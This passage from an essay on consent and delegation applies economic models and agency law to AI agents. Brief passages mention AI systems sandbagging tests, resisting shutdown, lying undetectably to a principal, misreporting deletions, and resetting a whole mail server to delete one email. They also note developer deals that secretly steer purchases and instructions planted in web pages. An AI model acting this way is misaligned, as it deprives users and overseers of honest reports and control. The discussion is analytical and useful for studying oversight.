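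*Moral Risk and Communicating Consent* (Bolinger 2019) argues that consent has to be observable, so that others can tell what they may do without wronging anyone. Suppose a patient asks for an optional operation that he never really wanted. If consent depended on his private wishes, a conscientious surgeon could hardly risk operating. Bolinger concludes that communicating consent is ordinarily enough to give it, even if the person doesn't intend to consent. Agency law protects sellers through apparent authority for much the same reason. In this respect, granting authority and giving consent are more alike than the argument for separating them suggests.

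It seems best to combine the two ideas. "Normative power" describes what an act does to people's rights and duties, and "informed" describes how well the person understood the act. A promise, like consent, can be informed or uninformed. So the owner can use a power distinct from ordinary permission, and we can still ask whether he understood what he was granting.

### The blank check

Suppose a woman signs a check, leaves the amount blank and gives it to her cousin, who fills in $40,000. She signed the check, but it is hard to say that she intended to pay $40,000 or any other particular sum. Critics of very broad grants can say the same about a general power of attorney. In their view, a grant too broad for the person to picture has no particular content, so signing it shows little more than a willingness to sign.

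*The Pathologies of Digital Consent*, by Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, gives some support to this objection. It argues that online consent is most valid when people are rarely asked for it, can vividly imagine the possible harm, and have reason to take the choice seriously. Someone who accepts a dozen sets of website terms in a week meets none of these conditions. Someone who signs one power of attorney in her life, in a lawyer's office, meets the first and usually the third. But she may not be able to imagine the harm, because her agent could do so many different things.

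One reply is that the principal can set limits. If the woman writes "not more than $500" on the check, she doesn't need to picture every amount, because she knows the most she can lose and can decide whether to risk it. A time limit or a list of reserved choices helps in the same way. A general power has no such ceiling, but a donor can still picture its extremes, which is what Justice Barrett's examples of the stamp collection and the dog were for. The agent's duty to act for the principal is also a limit, so the cousin may not fill in the blank for his own benefit. Limits work less well when the harm is hard to measure. Capping how far a manager may change the character of the menagerie is much harder than capping what she spends on animals.

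Another reply is that the principal can revoke the grant. A blank check is dangerous partly because the holder fills it in once and cashes it. A principal who can cancel the agent's authority keeps a say, and if she leaves it in place after seeing how the agent uses it, she arguably endorses it. But a donor of a power of attorney who doesn't know what her son is doing with it, or who has advanced dementia, isn't endorsing anything by leaving his authority in place.

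The replies are therefore strongest together. A grant that is both unlimited and irrevocable is close to a blank check, and a principal who will soon be unable to revoke has more reason to set limits at the start. Even then, the objection doesn't show that the principal signed without exercising her will. The woman who signed the check chose who would decide the amount. She may have chosen very badly, but it would be wrong to tell her afterwards that she had chosen the $40,000.

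### Defining consent down

Levinson and Pozen (2026), in *Disconsents*, give a reason to be careful about what the law calls consent. They argue that American law has come to rely more on consent over the past fifty years, while meaningful consent has become harder to get. Unequal bargaining power, missing information and common errors of reasoning all weaken it. Political polarization makes agreement harder to reach, which creates pressure to loosen or ignore the standards for valid consent. Their examples include data privacy, plea bargains and treaties.

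They call one possible response "defining consent down," and discuss it alongside abandoning consent, strengthening the rules that protect it, and improving the conditions in which people give it. They think changing the consent rules alone will usually fail to protect vulnerable people. The crisis of consent, as they call it, is fundamentally a loss of faith that the consent the law recognizes is worth much.

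Both the idea of consenting to a power and the idea that institutions can validate consent are open to this kind of abuse. A company could say that its customers gave fully informed consent to its power to change the terms whenever it likes, and that an internal ethics committee protected their autonomy. This would give the company a better-sounding defense without making the customers any better off. Treating authorization as a separate power doesn't remove the danger, since a nephew can pressure a dying man into signing whether the law treats his signature as consent or as authorization.

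Frischmann and Rajtmajer, in *Defending Consent in Privacy Law*, would instead raise the standard by requiring whoever designs a request for consent to produce reliable evidence that the person understood the important terms. A broad grant of authority could pass this test, because an examiner can check whether a donor understands a power without asking her to predict how it will be used. The psychiatrist who took JG through Hoffmann's four points did roughly this check, which a website could not do by asking for a click.

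A legal system can therefore accept broad delegation without lowering its standard of consent, as long as it accurately describes what the person agreed to. The American warning to tissue donors does this unusually well, because it includes the fact that they might have refused some of the studies. Telling a donor after such a study that she had given informed consent to it would be less honest.

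## When is it rational to let a better-informed agent decide?

A donor can fully understand a power of attorney and still be unwise to sign it. As JG's case showed, a court can register a power without having to decide whether it is in the donor's best interests. Validity depends on how the principal made the grant. The law mostly leaves the principal to judge whether the grant is wise, which depends on what the agent will probably do with it.

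Economists and philosophers have modeled this judgment. In most of their models, the agent knows something the principal doesn't but wants something slightly different, and the principal has to decide how much freedom to give the agent.

### What a known bias costs

The economist Bengt Holmström began developing the standard model in the late 1970s. Suppose the owner of the menagerie has to set next year's spending on animals, somewhere between nothing and $1 million. The right amount, in millions of dollars, is θ (theta). The owner thinks every value of θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. His manager knows θ exactly, but she always wants to spend a bit more, θ + *b*, where *b* is her bias. The owner's loss from a mistake is the square of its size, so overspending by 0.2 gives a loss of 0.04, and overspending by 0.4 gives a loss four times as large. He can't use bonuses or fines to change what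 she wants.

If the manager's bias *b* is 0.2 and the owner decides alone, his best choice is the middle, 0.5, and his average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If he gives her full discretion, she overspends by 0.2 every time, and his loss is *b*², or 0.040. He does better by delegating because her information reduces his loss by more than her bias adds to it.

He can do better still by setting a cap, *c*. When θ is below *c* − *b*, the manager gets her way, which costs *b*². When θ is higher, she spends *c*, which costs (*c* − θ)². Averaging over every value of θ gives

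cost = *b*²(*c* − *b*) + [*b*³ + (1 − *c*)³]/3.

As the cap rises, this cost changes at the rate *b*² − (1 − *c*)², which is zero when *c* = 1 − *b*. The best cap is therefore 0.8, which lowers the cost to *b*² − 4*b*³/3, or about 0.029. This cap stops the manager only when θ is above 0.6. If the owner knew only that θ was between 0.6 and 1, he would choose the midpoint, 0.8, himself.

| Bias | Deciding alone | Full discretion | Best cap | Cost with best cap |
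|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.8 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.7 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.6 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.5 | 0.083 |

Full discretion becomes worse than deciding alone once the bias passes about 0.29, but a capped grant is still worth making until the bias reaches 0.5. At that point the manager always spends up to the cap, so the result is the same as if the owner had picked the figure himself. Anything that reduces her bias from 0.4 to 0.2, such as a fiduciary duty she takes seriously, cuts the expected loss under the best grant by more than half and raises the best cap. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2011) discusses this as the "Ally Principle," that a less biased agent should get more discretion.

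If the owner instead asked the manager for θ and decided for himself, she would exaggerate, he would discount what she told him, and much of her information would be lost. *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) shows that even when the best possible neutral go-between filters her advice before passing it on, his average loss is *b*(1 − *b*)/3. With a bias of 0.2 that is 0.053, so he would do better to let her decide, even without a cap. The capped grant does better than advice at every bias below 0.5. The paper also proves that, under Holmström's assumptions, no other binding rule improves on the cap, including rules that use a lottery.

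The capped grant works only if the owner leaves the manager's choices alone. When she spends 0.6, he can work out that θ is 0.4, and he will be tempted to cut the budget. If she expects that, her choice becomes mere advice, and she will exaggerate again. Agency law makes it hard for him to commit to not interfering, because he can revoke her authority whatever he promised. His power to step in protects him from a bad manager, but in this model it also makes a good manager less useful. Aghion and Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, find a related trade-off. Giving an agent more "real" authority, meaning effective control over decisions, encourages initiative but reduces the principal's control.

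### When a cap is the wrong limit

The cap works well partly because every θ is assumed to be equally likely. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) gives an example in which the right amount is either 0.4 or 0.9, with equal chances, and the agent's bias is 0.1. The best cap is 0.9, and it leaves an average loss of 0.005 because the agent still spends 0.5 when 0.4 would be right. If the principal instead permits only 0.4 and 0.9, the loss is zero, because an agent who wants 0.5 will choose 0.4, the closer amount.

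Anesi and Seidmann show that such a list removes the whole loss if the possible right answers are equally likely and evenly spaced, with gaps of at least twice the bias. A hospital that could sensibly open one, two or three new wards might therefore do better to list those options than to set a maximum budget. A continuous range is still often best. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) gives general conditions for this, which hold when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's.

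An owner who has never run a menagerie may have no idea how likely the different values of θ are. In *Delegation without Priors*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) suppose that such a principal judges each rule by its worst case. With a bias of 0.2, the principal's loss under full discretion is never more than 0.04. The cap of 0.8 has the same worst case, because spending falls 0.2 short when θ is 1. No fixed limit beats full discretion until the bias passes 0.5, and beyond that the principal should fix the amount at 0.5.

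A lottery over limits can do better. With a bias of 0.5, the principal could fix spending at 0.25 with a probability of one third, and otherwise let the agent choose anything from 0.5 to 1. The worst-case average cost then falls from 0.25 to about 0.19. The best rule always offers a low default amount, forbids amounts just above it, and may also allow a higher range with randomly chosen ends. Few people would probably put such a rule in a power of attorney, but it has the practical advantage that the principal needs to know only an upper bound on the bias, not its exact size.

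A cap still limits the owner's loss if he underestimates the manager's bias toward spending. Suppose he sets the cap at 0.8, expecting a bias of 0.2, and it turns out to be 0.4. His average loss is 0.088, slightly worse than if he decided alone but much better than the 0.160 he would face without a cap. However large her bias toward spending, the cap keeps his average loss below about 0.174. But it protects him only against the overspending he expected. If she always wants to spend 0.4 too little, she never reaches the cap, and his average loss is the full 0.160.

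### Trusting an agent with every decision

Holmström's owner knows how his manager is biased and that she is right about θ, but someone thinking of relying on an AI system may know neither. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) models a principal who is unsure about both the agent's beliefs and its values. It begins with the question of when the principal should be willing to leave every decision to the agent, whatever the options turn out to be.

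Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021 that a principal who shares the agent's values should be willing to delegate every decision to the agent if and only if she has **total trust** in the agent. Total trust means that whenever she learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least *t*, she also expects it to be at least *t*, for every quantity and every *t*.

If the owner trusts the manager's estimates any less than fully, there is some possible purchase he would do better to refuse than to leave to her. Suppose a camel costs $10,000, and the manager will buy it if she expects it to bring in at least that much. The owner knows that, even after learning she expected this, he would still expect only $8,000. By his own estimate, he then loses $2,000 whenever she buys, so he would do better to refuse the camel himself.

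Total trust does not require the principal to copy the agent's beliefs. An example from Herrmann and colleagues has two possible states, such as the north road being clear or the south road being clear. The principal thinks each is 50 percent likely. Taking the clear road is worth 1 and taking the blocked one is worth -1, so both choices have an expected payoff of 0. The agent is better informed. When the north road is clear, the agent thinks that is 80 percent likely, and when the south road is clear, it thinks that is 90 percent likely. It therefore expects 0.6 from the north road in the first case and 0.8 from the south road in the second, and it picks the right road every time. Delegating raises the principal's expected payoff from 0 to 1. A principal who learned which road the agent favored would be certain that road was clear, even though the agent is never certain.

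Once values can differ, leaving every decision to the agent requires near-perfect alignment. Whenever the principal would prefer one option to another after learning what the agent believes and values, the agent must prefer it too. The proof takes any possible disagreement and constructs a decision that the principal should not leave to the agent. Suppose the menagerie's owner would rather buy a young pony than an old circus lion, but isn't sure whether his manager is a rescuer, who would prefer the lion. He can choose between two plans that are identical unless she is a rescuer, in which case one buys the lion and the other buys the pony. She will pick the lion whenever the choice matters, so the owner should make it himself, however good she is at everything else.

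This standard is high because the theorem assumes that the principal might face even contrived choices like that one. It also assumes that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values. Most principals delegate a much narrower set of decisions, so they can tolerate a good deal of disagreement.

Herrmann and colleagues illustrate this with a bet on rain. A principal who thinks rain is 50 percent likely will be offered a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know. The agent shares her values and will estimate the chance of rain at either 60 or 40 percent. She thinks the agent is far too cautious. She is certain that it will rain if the agent's estimate is 60 percent, and that it won't if the estimate is 40 percent.

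If the ticket costs less than 40 cents, the agent buys it whatever its estimate, and if it costs more than 60 cents, the agent never buys it. The principal would do the same if she decided alone. Between those prices, the agent buys only when rain is coming. At 50 cents, delegating is worth 25 cents on average, while deciding alone is worth nothing. So delegating never hurts her and sometimes helps, even though the two disagree. For example, if the ticket cost 90 cents and she knew that the agent's estimate was 60 percent, she would want to buy it and the agent would not.

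In that case she would do even better if the agent gave her its estimate and let her decide. The rain bet shows that delegating can beat deciding in ignorance, but not that it beats asking. The menagerie's owner is in the opposite position, because his manager has a reason to distort whatever she tells him. Asking is therefore more attractive when the principal doubts the agent's judgment than when she doubts its motives, provided she has time to ask and can understand the answer.

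### An agent with more reach

A more capable agent also faces different problems than its principal would. Herrmann and colleagues use **reach** to mean the problems an agent can get to and the acts available to it. An AI system might enter a high-stakes automated negotiation that its principal would never have faced, or have ways of manipulating people that she lacks. She then has to compare how well she would do on the problems she would face with how well the agent would serve her on the problems it would face.

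In their example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, and each opens a box only if its average payoff is at least zero. Bob can reach two boxes that Alice can't.

| Box | Equally likely payoffs | Average | Opened? | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6, 3, 9 | 2.00 | Yes | Both |
| 2 | −8, −4, 12 | 0.00 | Yes | Both |
| 3 | −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | No | Both |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.50 | Yes | Bob |
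| 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5.00 | Yes | Bob |

If each person is equally likely to meet any box within reach, Alice's average payoff is 0.67 and Bob's is 1.90. Alice should let Bob act for her, although he is no wiser than she is. She could pay him a fee of 1 each time and still do better than she would by acting herself. In an extreme case, she might gain by using someone who wanted to harm her, if the worst he could do still left her better off than the best she could do alone.

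Herrmann and colleagues score Alice and Bob by the average cost of their mistakes minus the average gain from their correct choices, so a lower score is better. Opening a box that holds a loss and leaving a box shut when it holds a gain both count as mistakes. Alice scores −0.11 and Bob −1.57, so Bob also does better on this measure.

However, the score can mislead when the two people face different problems, because it penalizes them for missing gains that they were right to pass up. Suppose Alice's only box were empty and Bob's only box were the third one, which he sensibly leaves shut. Both would end up with nothing, yet Bob's score would be 1.67 worse. Comparing average payoffs seems safer, and it gives the same answer as comparing mistakes when both people face the same problems.

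Reach can also make the arrangement bad for Alice. Suppose there is a sixth box that costs her 20 but pays Bob a private bonus, and he encounters it as often as each of the others. Her average payoff falls to −1.75, even though he handles the other five boxes perfectly. She would be better off without him if the sixth box cost her anything more than 5.5. But she can calculate this only if she knows the sixth box exists.

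### Limits that miss an option

A cap can control the menagerie's manager because her decision is a single number. The AI-written plan for the hospital group has thousands of linked steps, and a budget limit would not stop it from closing a night clinic that nobody had thought to mention. Even in Holmström's model, occasional surprises like this would eliminate the owner's gain from delegating. With a bias of 0.2, the capped grant is worth 0.054 more to the owner than deciding alone. An action outside the model that caused him a loss of 1, as much as the largest possible budgeting error, would eliminate that gain if the agent took it one time in 18.

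The approach of Herrmann and colleagues requires sensible probabilities for what the agent will encounter and how it will behave, but not a list of limits. A principal can partly learn these probabilities by delegating repeatedly and tracking the results. Herrmann and colleagues accept that this becomes less useful as the stakes rise, since even one bad trial may be unacceptable. They also assume that principal and agent both maximize expected utility, which they say is rarely true in practice, particularly for AI systems built on neural networks.

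Testing the agent beforehand might supply better probabilities, but a capable system can deliberately do badly on a test. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies a designer who knows neither an AI system's bias nor its abilities. If more capable systems are less biased, she can use tests to set permissions as well as if she had known both. If more capable systems are more biased, testing doesn't help, and she should give every system the same set of permitted actions. *Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias* similarly finds that a single cap for all agents is best if the principal's losses grow steeply enough with the size of the error.

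Another kind of limit restricts how much the agent can affect. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, imagine a designer who knows that a risky treatment works for 40 percent of patients, but not which ones. Treating a patient who needs it has a payoff of 1 and treating one who doesn't has a payoff of -1, so without more information she should treat nobody. She lets an AI system use some attribute that divides the patients into groups of 40 and 60 percent, and asks it how the attribute relates to the need for treatment.

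At best, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, the system reports this truthfully, and her average payoff is 0.4. But a hostile system could report that two thirds of the larger group need treatment and that nobody in the smaller group does. This fits the 40 percent she knows about, so she can't detect the lie. She then treats the larger group, where nobody needs treatment, and her average payoff is −0.6. If these were the only two possibilities, she would have to be more than 60 percent confident that the system was helpful before relying on it.

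She can reduce the danger by giving the system less information. Suppose she knows that only 25 percent of patients need treatment, and the attribute separates 1 percent of patients from the other 99 percent. A hostile system can then cause needless treatment for at most 1 percent of patients, because she would not believe that most of the larger group needed it. A helpful system can also do less good. The protection depends on what she already knows. If she knows that half of all patients need treatment, the system has more ways to mislead her because it could persuade her to treat either group.

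This limit works without her foreseeing which lies the system might tell, as long as the system can affect patients only through its answer to her question. A system that could also order drugs or change medical records would need other limits, such as formal permission rules, and somebody would have to think of those actions before setting those limits.

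## Can an AI system be an agent in the legal sense?

The legal definition of an agent is narrower than the one in economists' models, which covers anything that chooses for someone else, whether it is a manager or a program. Under section 1.04 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, a principal or agent must be a person, which means a human being, an organization, a government or some other entity that can hold rights and take on obligations. A company qualifies because it can own property and lose it in a lawsuit. A comment to the section excludes computer programs, which it calls "instrumentalities of the persons who use them." In 2006 the Restatement's chief drafter, DeMott, compared software agents to a typewriter, a calculator and a fax machine.

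The comment describes the position only "at present," which leaves room for change. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, finds an apparent consensus that AI agents can't be agents at common law, but he points out that the Restatement cites only one article in support and omits earlier scholars who disagreed. Some scholars argue that agency law has always treated agents as intelligent actors who use discretion and sometimes ignore their instructions. That description fits an AI agent that plans and books a holiday much better than it fits a fax machine.

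Whether the law classifies an AI system as an agent also affects third parties, so the resemblance doesn't settle the matter. Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar whom Kolt quotes, argues that agency law stops being useful in the cases where AI is most troublesome. A principal ordinarily isn't liable for what an agent does outside its actual or apparent authority. If the law counted AI software as an agent, a stranger harmed by something the user never permitted or seemed to permit might be left with a claim against the software, which owns nothing. Treating the software as a tool makes it easier to hold someone with assets responsible.

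### Contracts that nobody reviewed

American law lets AI agents make binding contracts without treating them as legal agents. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, lets the parties' "electronic agents" form a contract even if no human knew what the programs were doing or reviewed the terms. Baker McKenzie's *Legal Accountability for AI Agents* (2026) explains that under the similar federal E-SIGN Act, a court can't refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it. This applies only if the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound," which courts still have to decide.

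Attribution is easy when the software does what its user asked. But suppose the menagerie's owner tells an AI agent to order hay and spend no more than $5,000, and it orders $9,000 worth from a farm that knows nothing about the limit. If a human manager had done this, the farm's claim would depend on her actual or apparent authority. If the AI is only a tool, however, it has no authority to exceed. On a strict view, the order is then the owner's, as if he had typed the wrong number himself, and he must pay unless another rule, such as the law of mistake, excuses him.

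A court needn't be that strict. Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* suggests asking when a principal's delegation and the AI agent's later conduct together amount to assent, and whether the AI agent stayed within the principal's limits. This brings back the idea of authority without making the software a legal agent. A court would still have to consider the farm, which couldn't see the $5,000 limit. Apparent authority is the obvious model for protecting the farm.

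### What courts have decided

In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, treated an AI agent as a tool in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity. Perplexity's web browser includes an AI agent that can shop on Amazon for users. Amazon argued that Perplexity was violating the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids accessing a computer without authorization. A trial judge had agreed in March. According to the Harvard JOLT Digest, she distinguished the user's consent from Amazon's and concluded that Perplexity lost its right of access when Amazon withdrew permission.

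The appeals court vacated the injunction against Perplexity. The court called the AI agent "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes," and found that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's servers (Ballard Spahr, 2026). In September the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The decision settles less about agency law than the quotation suggests, because it interprets a statute about computer access. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the court answered a new question on the facts presented. One of those facts was that Perplexity's design sent screen information through the user's own device. A court might reach a different result for an AI agent that runs entirely on its maker's servers.

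In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal also held the airline responsible for its chatbot's misrepresentations. It rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, calling the argument "remarkable." A California statute in force since January 2026 similarly bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

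In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court held a cryptocurrency exchange to trades that no human had foreseen or specifically authorized. The court looked to the programmer's state of mind to decide whether there had been a mistake. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) note a dissenting judge's view that treating a programmer's intention as the algorithm's is a legal fiction. They think the fiction becomes more strained as software departs from what its operator contemplated. The developers of a modern AI agent may never have thought about the deal it eventually makes, whereas a programmer who wrote a pricing formula at least knew the formula.

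No country has made an AI system a legal person, according to Blycha and colleagues. Laws in Wyoming and the Marshall Islands come closest by recognizing organizations run partly by software, but the legal person is the organization, not its software. LiveLaw's *Law Of Agency And AI Agent* asks whether an autonomous system can bind anyone under India's contract statute, which defines an agent as a person. If the system can't be an agent there, a court would need another legal basis for holding the user to the contract.

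### Which agency problems carry over?

These rulings all concern who is bound by an AI system's acts and who pays for them. Designers can also use agency law as a template for how an AI system should behave, and for that purpose legal personhood doesn't matter. A company can build a shopping assistant that reveals conflicts of interest, as a good real estate agent would, without supposing that anyone could sue the assistant. Kolt mainly uses agency law this way, as a framework for studying AI agents, and doesn't argue that it already applies to them.

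His running example is a test proposed by the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman, in which a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. Before the task starts, the user may not know whether a general-purpose assistant can run a shop. Afterwards, she can see the profit but may not know whether the system misled customers to get it.

The instruction also leaves a great deal to discretion, since it doesn't specify a platform, a product or an acceptable way to advertise. Kolt suggests training AI agents to be uncertain about what their principals want, so that they ask more often. This would help with obvious ambiguities, but too many questions would defeat the purpose of delegating, as they would with a human agent.

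On loyalty, Kolt finds limited but growing evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own. They can also fail their users without such interests, for example by using confidential information to create marketing or train new models. An AI agent can also create other AI agents to help it. A human agent may appoint a subagent if she reasonably believes that the principal consents, or in an emergency when she can't reach the principal. The user of an AI agent may not know that its subagents exist, and Kolt asks whether the subagents should report to the user or only to the AI agent that created them.

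### Why the usual controls may fail

A commission motivates a human agent because she wants the money, but an AI agent has no use for it. Developers could train one to value its own funds, but the philosopher Matthew Oliver, whom Kolt cites, points out that this would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Many failures also have nothing to do with motivation. For example, a bonus would not correct a customer-service system that gives wrong answers about a policy it has never encountered.

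Monitoring is difficult because AI agents can work faster, and in greater numbers, than people can follow. It is also odd to rely on people to check a system they adopted because it outperforms them. A second AI system could do the checking, but it may share the first one's faults, and people may trust the pair too much. But an AI agent can keep a detailed record of everything it does, and researchers can run experiments on it that they couldn't run on an employee, which makes it easier to monitor in some ways.

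If monitoring reveals a problem, a principal can dismiss a human agent, sue her or tell others not to hire her. A business that depends on an AI agent may find it costly to shut down, and a capable system might resist. Fines and prison do not deter an AI agent. Training it to value its freedom would make the threat of shutdown a deterrent, but would also give it a reason to resist.

These arguments about incentives and punishment apply to the software, not to the companies that make and run it. Companies care about fines and lost customers, so making them liable can change what they build. Kolt recommends allocating liability among the people and companies involved and making it easier to see how AI agents work. The monitoring problem is harder to solve by shifting liability, because a court also has to find out what went wrong.

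### The $450 offer

In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026), law professor Deven Desai and computer scientist Mark Riedl make fuller use of the agency-law template. They would treat agency law as "a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet," and then look for engineering that meets it. They oppose applying the law directly to software.

A specification in computing describes what a program is supposed to do, and nobody can write one that covers every situation. A principal's instructions are also incomplete. The law fills the gaps with implied authority, while computer scientists use value alignment, which means training a system to act on people's intentions and values in situations its instructions don't cover. An AI assistant that is told to get coffee and buys a $12,000 espresso machine has failed by both standards.

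The two differ slightly because authority depends on what a particular principal has conveyed. A system whose developer trained it to respect what most people want could still buy cobras for an owner who can't bear snakes.

Desai and Riedl rely partly on ordinary software to enforce limits. Online businesses commonly exchange orders through an application programming interface (API), which defines the requests one program may make of another. If an AI agent tries to order a thousand pizzas, the restaurant's server can reject the order, whatever the AI agent's goal. In one respect, this limit is stronger than a legal duty, which a human agent can break. It works less well when an AI agent clicks through a website as a human customer would, because the AI agent then doesn't need the API.

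An API also doesn't protect against disloyalty. In Riedl and Desai's example, an AI shopping agent chooses a $450 offer over a $425 one because the agent's maker has a deal with the seller. Nothing in the order would make the seller's server reject it, and the price may be within the user's budget. Yet a human agent who did the same for a secret commission would be disloyal even if the more expensive offer was better. The menagerie's manager was likewise disloyal when she secretly sold her principal her own giraffe, even though it was healthy.

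Desai and Riedl find that computer science lacks this idea of loyalty, and they want developers to make it part of alignment. They also want AI agents to explain what they are about to do, so that users can stop a purchase instead of only complaining afterwards. An explanation would help with the $450 offer only if it mentioned the deal.

### Who else is giving the instructions?

The developer's influence raises a problem for both uses of agency law. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that developers are **shadow principals**. They design, build and market AI agents, and they keep a persistent, extensive and largely hidden influence over what those agents do for users. Their control is incomplete because users also give instructions. She thinks current agency law can't deal adequately with shadow principals, but she wants to adapt its tools rather than abandon them.

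An agent can legally have more than one principal. A real estate agent can act for both sides of a sale if both agree, and a financial adviser's client usually knows that the adviser works for a firm. A developer is different because it shapes the AI agent before the user arrives, and the user may never see the developer's instructions. A user can't consent to a second principal's instructions without knowing about them.

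Requiring AI agents to follow only their users would be dangerous, since some of a developer's hidden rules stop the software from helping a user hurt other people. Under agency law, a human agent needn't obey unlawful instructions and can refuse to forge a check without being disloyal. The same principle could help distinguish a developer's rule against fraud from its rule favoring a partner's $450 offer. Some rules will be harder to classify, such as one that blocks a lawful but risky investment and also protects the developer from a lawsuit.

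### Are AI agents ready for fiduciary duties?

Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, also begin with the number of companies that shape an AI agent. One may train the underlying model, another may run it, and a third may build the product, so there is no single agent facing a single principal. They then argue that AI agents can't fulfill four of the main fiduciary duties:

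- Loyalty fails because companies' interests enter through training and hidden instructions. Outsiders can interfere too, since the system can't reliably tell its user's instructions from ones that a stranger has planted in an email or web page.
- Disclosure fails because an AI agent doesn't reliably know what it has done or what a task will cost. One told a researcher that it had deleted certain names, although they remained in its current session.
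- Care fails because AI agents are unreliable, and because no licensing exams, malpractice cases or professional codes define what a competent one would do. One reset an entire mail server to delete a single email.
- Obedience fails in both directions, since AI agents miss lawful instructions and follow harmful ones.

The argument that AI systems can't meet an agent's duty of disclosure rests partly on too demanding a standard. Cheong and colleagues point out that a model's written reasoning often doesn't show how it reached its answer. But the duty in section 8.11 is to pass on material facts, and human agents can be wrong about their own motives too. The menagerie's manager may misunderstand why she bought her own giraffe and still tell the owner that it was hers. An AI agent that wrongly reports a deletion has a much more basic failing, because it misstates what happened.

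Some of the other failures may also be temporary. Any new occupation starts without professional standards, and Cheong and colleagues accept that the failures they describe may look different in a year. But better models won't give an AI agent assets, a reputation or freedom to lose. They also won't by themselves reveal to an injured user which of several companies caused the harm. She might need internal records to tell whether the fault lay in the training, the product's hidden instructions or a tool the product used.

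These are good reasons for a court not to treat today's software as a legal agent, but designers can still keep an agent's duties as goals, because software's failure to meet them doesn't show that they are the wrong standard. The reasons also matter to users, who may hear the word "agent" and assume they have the legal protections that come with one. Cheong and colleagues propose that companies state plainly that their products are not fiduciaries, much as financial advisers disclose whether they are fiduciaries or brokers.

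### Putting the duty on the companies

Software may be unable to owe anyone a duty, but the companies behind it can. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, propose making developers and deployers the fiduciaries, especially in high-stakes consumer services. Developers train the underlying models, and deployers offer the AI agents to users. In their brief, written for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, these companies would have at least four obligations:

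- to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the AI agent's decisions
- not to steer users toward their own or their partners' products in ways that materially undermine the users' interests
- to use the data they collect only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to other uses
- to get the user's express consent before certain high-stakes actions.

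The shopping agent's maker would therefore have to disclose its deal with the seller, and it might also have to stop the deal from influencing the agent's choice.

Under the proposal, a company would owe the duty only when an AI agent it controls acts for a user with delegated authority, and only within that delegation. The model is ERISA, the 1974 federal pension law, which makes a company a fiduciary only "to the extent" that it performs certain functions. Genasci Smith and colleagues would start with health care and finance, where companies already have to balance duties to patients or clients against duties to shareholders.

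They think this duty needs a statute or regulation. Courts are unlikely to impose it under common law, because agency requires the principal to control the agent, and a user doesn't control the company that made her assistant. A 2024 ruling in *Mobley v. Workday*, which Blycha and colleagues cite, gives slight support to the opposite view. A federal judge let a job applicant pursue a claim that Workday, not the AI screening software it supplied, had acted as an agent for employers. But the claim was about discrimination in hiring, and the ruling doesn't establish that such a company owes loyalty to the people who use its products.

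Congress hasn't passed such a law. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner published a discussion draft of an AI AGENT Act, under which providers would register with the Federal Trade Commission. The act would also forbid AI agents from benefiting their providers at the user's expense.

Even with a statute, enforcement would be difficult. A user who overpays by $25 may never discover it, and she probably wouldn't sue if she did. Genasci Smith and colleagues accept that private lawsuits won't be enough and also want companies to report serious incidents to the Federal Trade Commission. Naming both developers and deployers makes it harder for each to blame the other. But unless the statute divides responsibility carefully, it could also make a developer answer for instructions that a deployer added without telling the developer.

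A company may also owe loyalty to users who want opposite things. Kolt imagines a buyer and a seller whose AI agents come from the same company and negotiate with each other. A human agent representing both sides would need their consent, and a company with millions of users could face this conflict constantly. Lina Khan and David Pozen, writing about similar proposals for online platforms, warned that a fiduciary with sharply opposed loyalties "teeters on the edge of contradiction." Limiting the duty to the delegated task doesn't remove the conflict, because the two users are opponents in the same task. The statute might have to require the company to keep their information separate and tell both of them about the arrangement.

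A duty of loyalty also wouldn't help a user whose shopping agent picked the $450 offer because it misread the page. Cheong and colleagues suggest strict liability for defined kinds of harm, under which a company would pay without proof of fault. They also suggest requiring companies that hold the evidence to disprove their responsibility. California is trying another approach, which doesn't require showing that any software was anyone's agent. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state sued the OpenAI Foundation in November 2026, alleging that OpenAI had endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

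The Stanford proposal is mainly about consumers, so it might not protect managers who ask an AI system to reorganize their hospitals. These managers may have more bargaining power than online shoppers, and could write loyalty and reporting duties into their contract with the supplier. The hospital group could then sue the supplier for breach of contract if it discovered that the system had favored a medical-equipment company with which the supplier had a secret deal.

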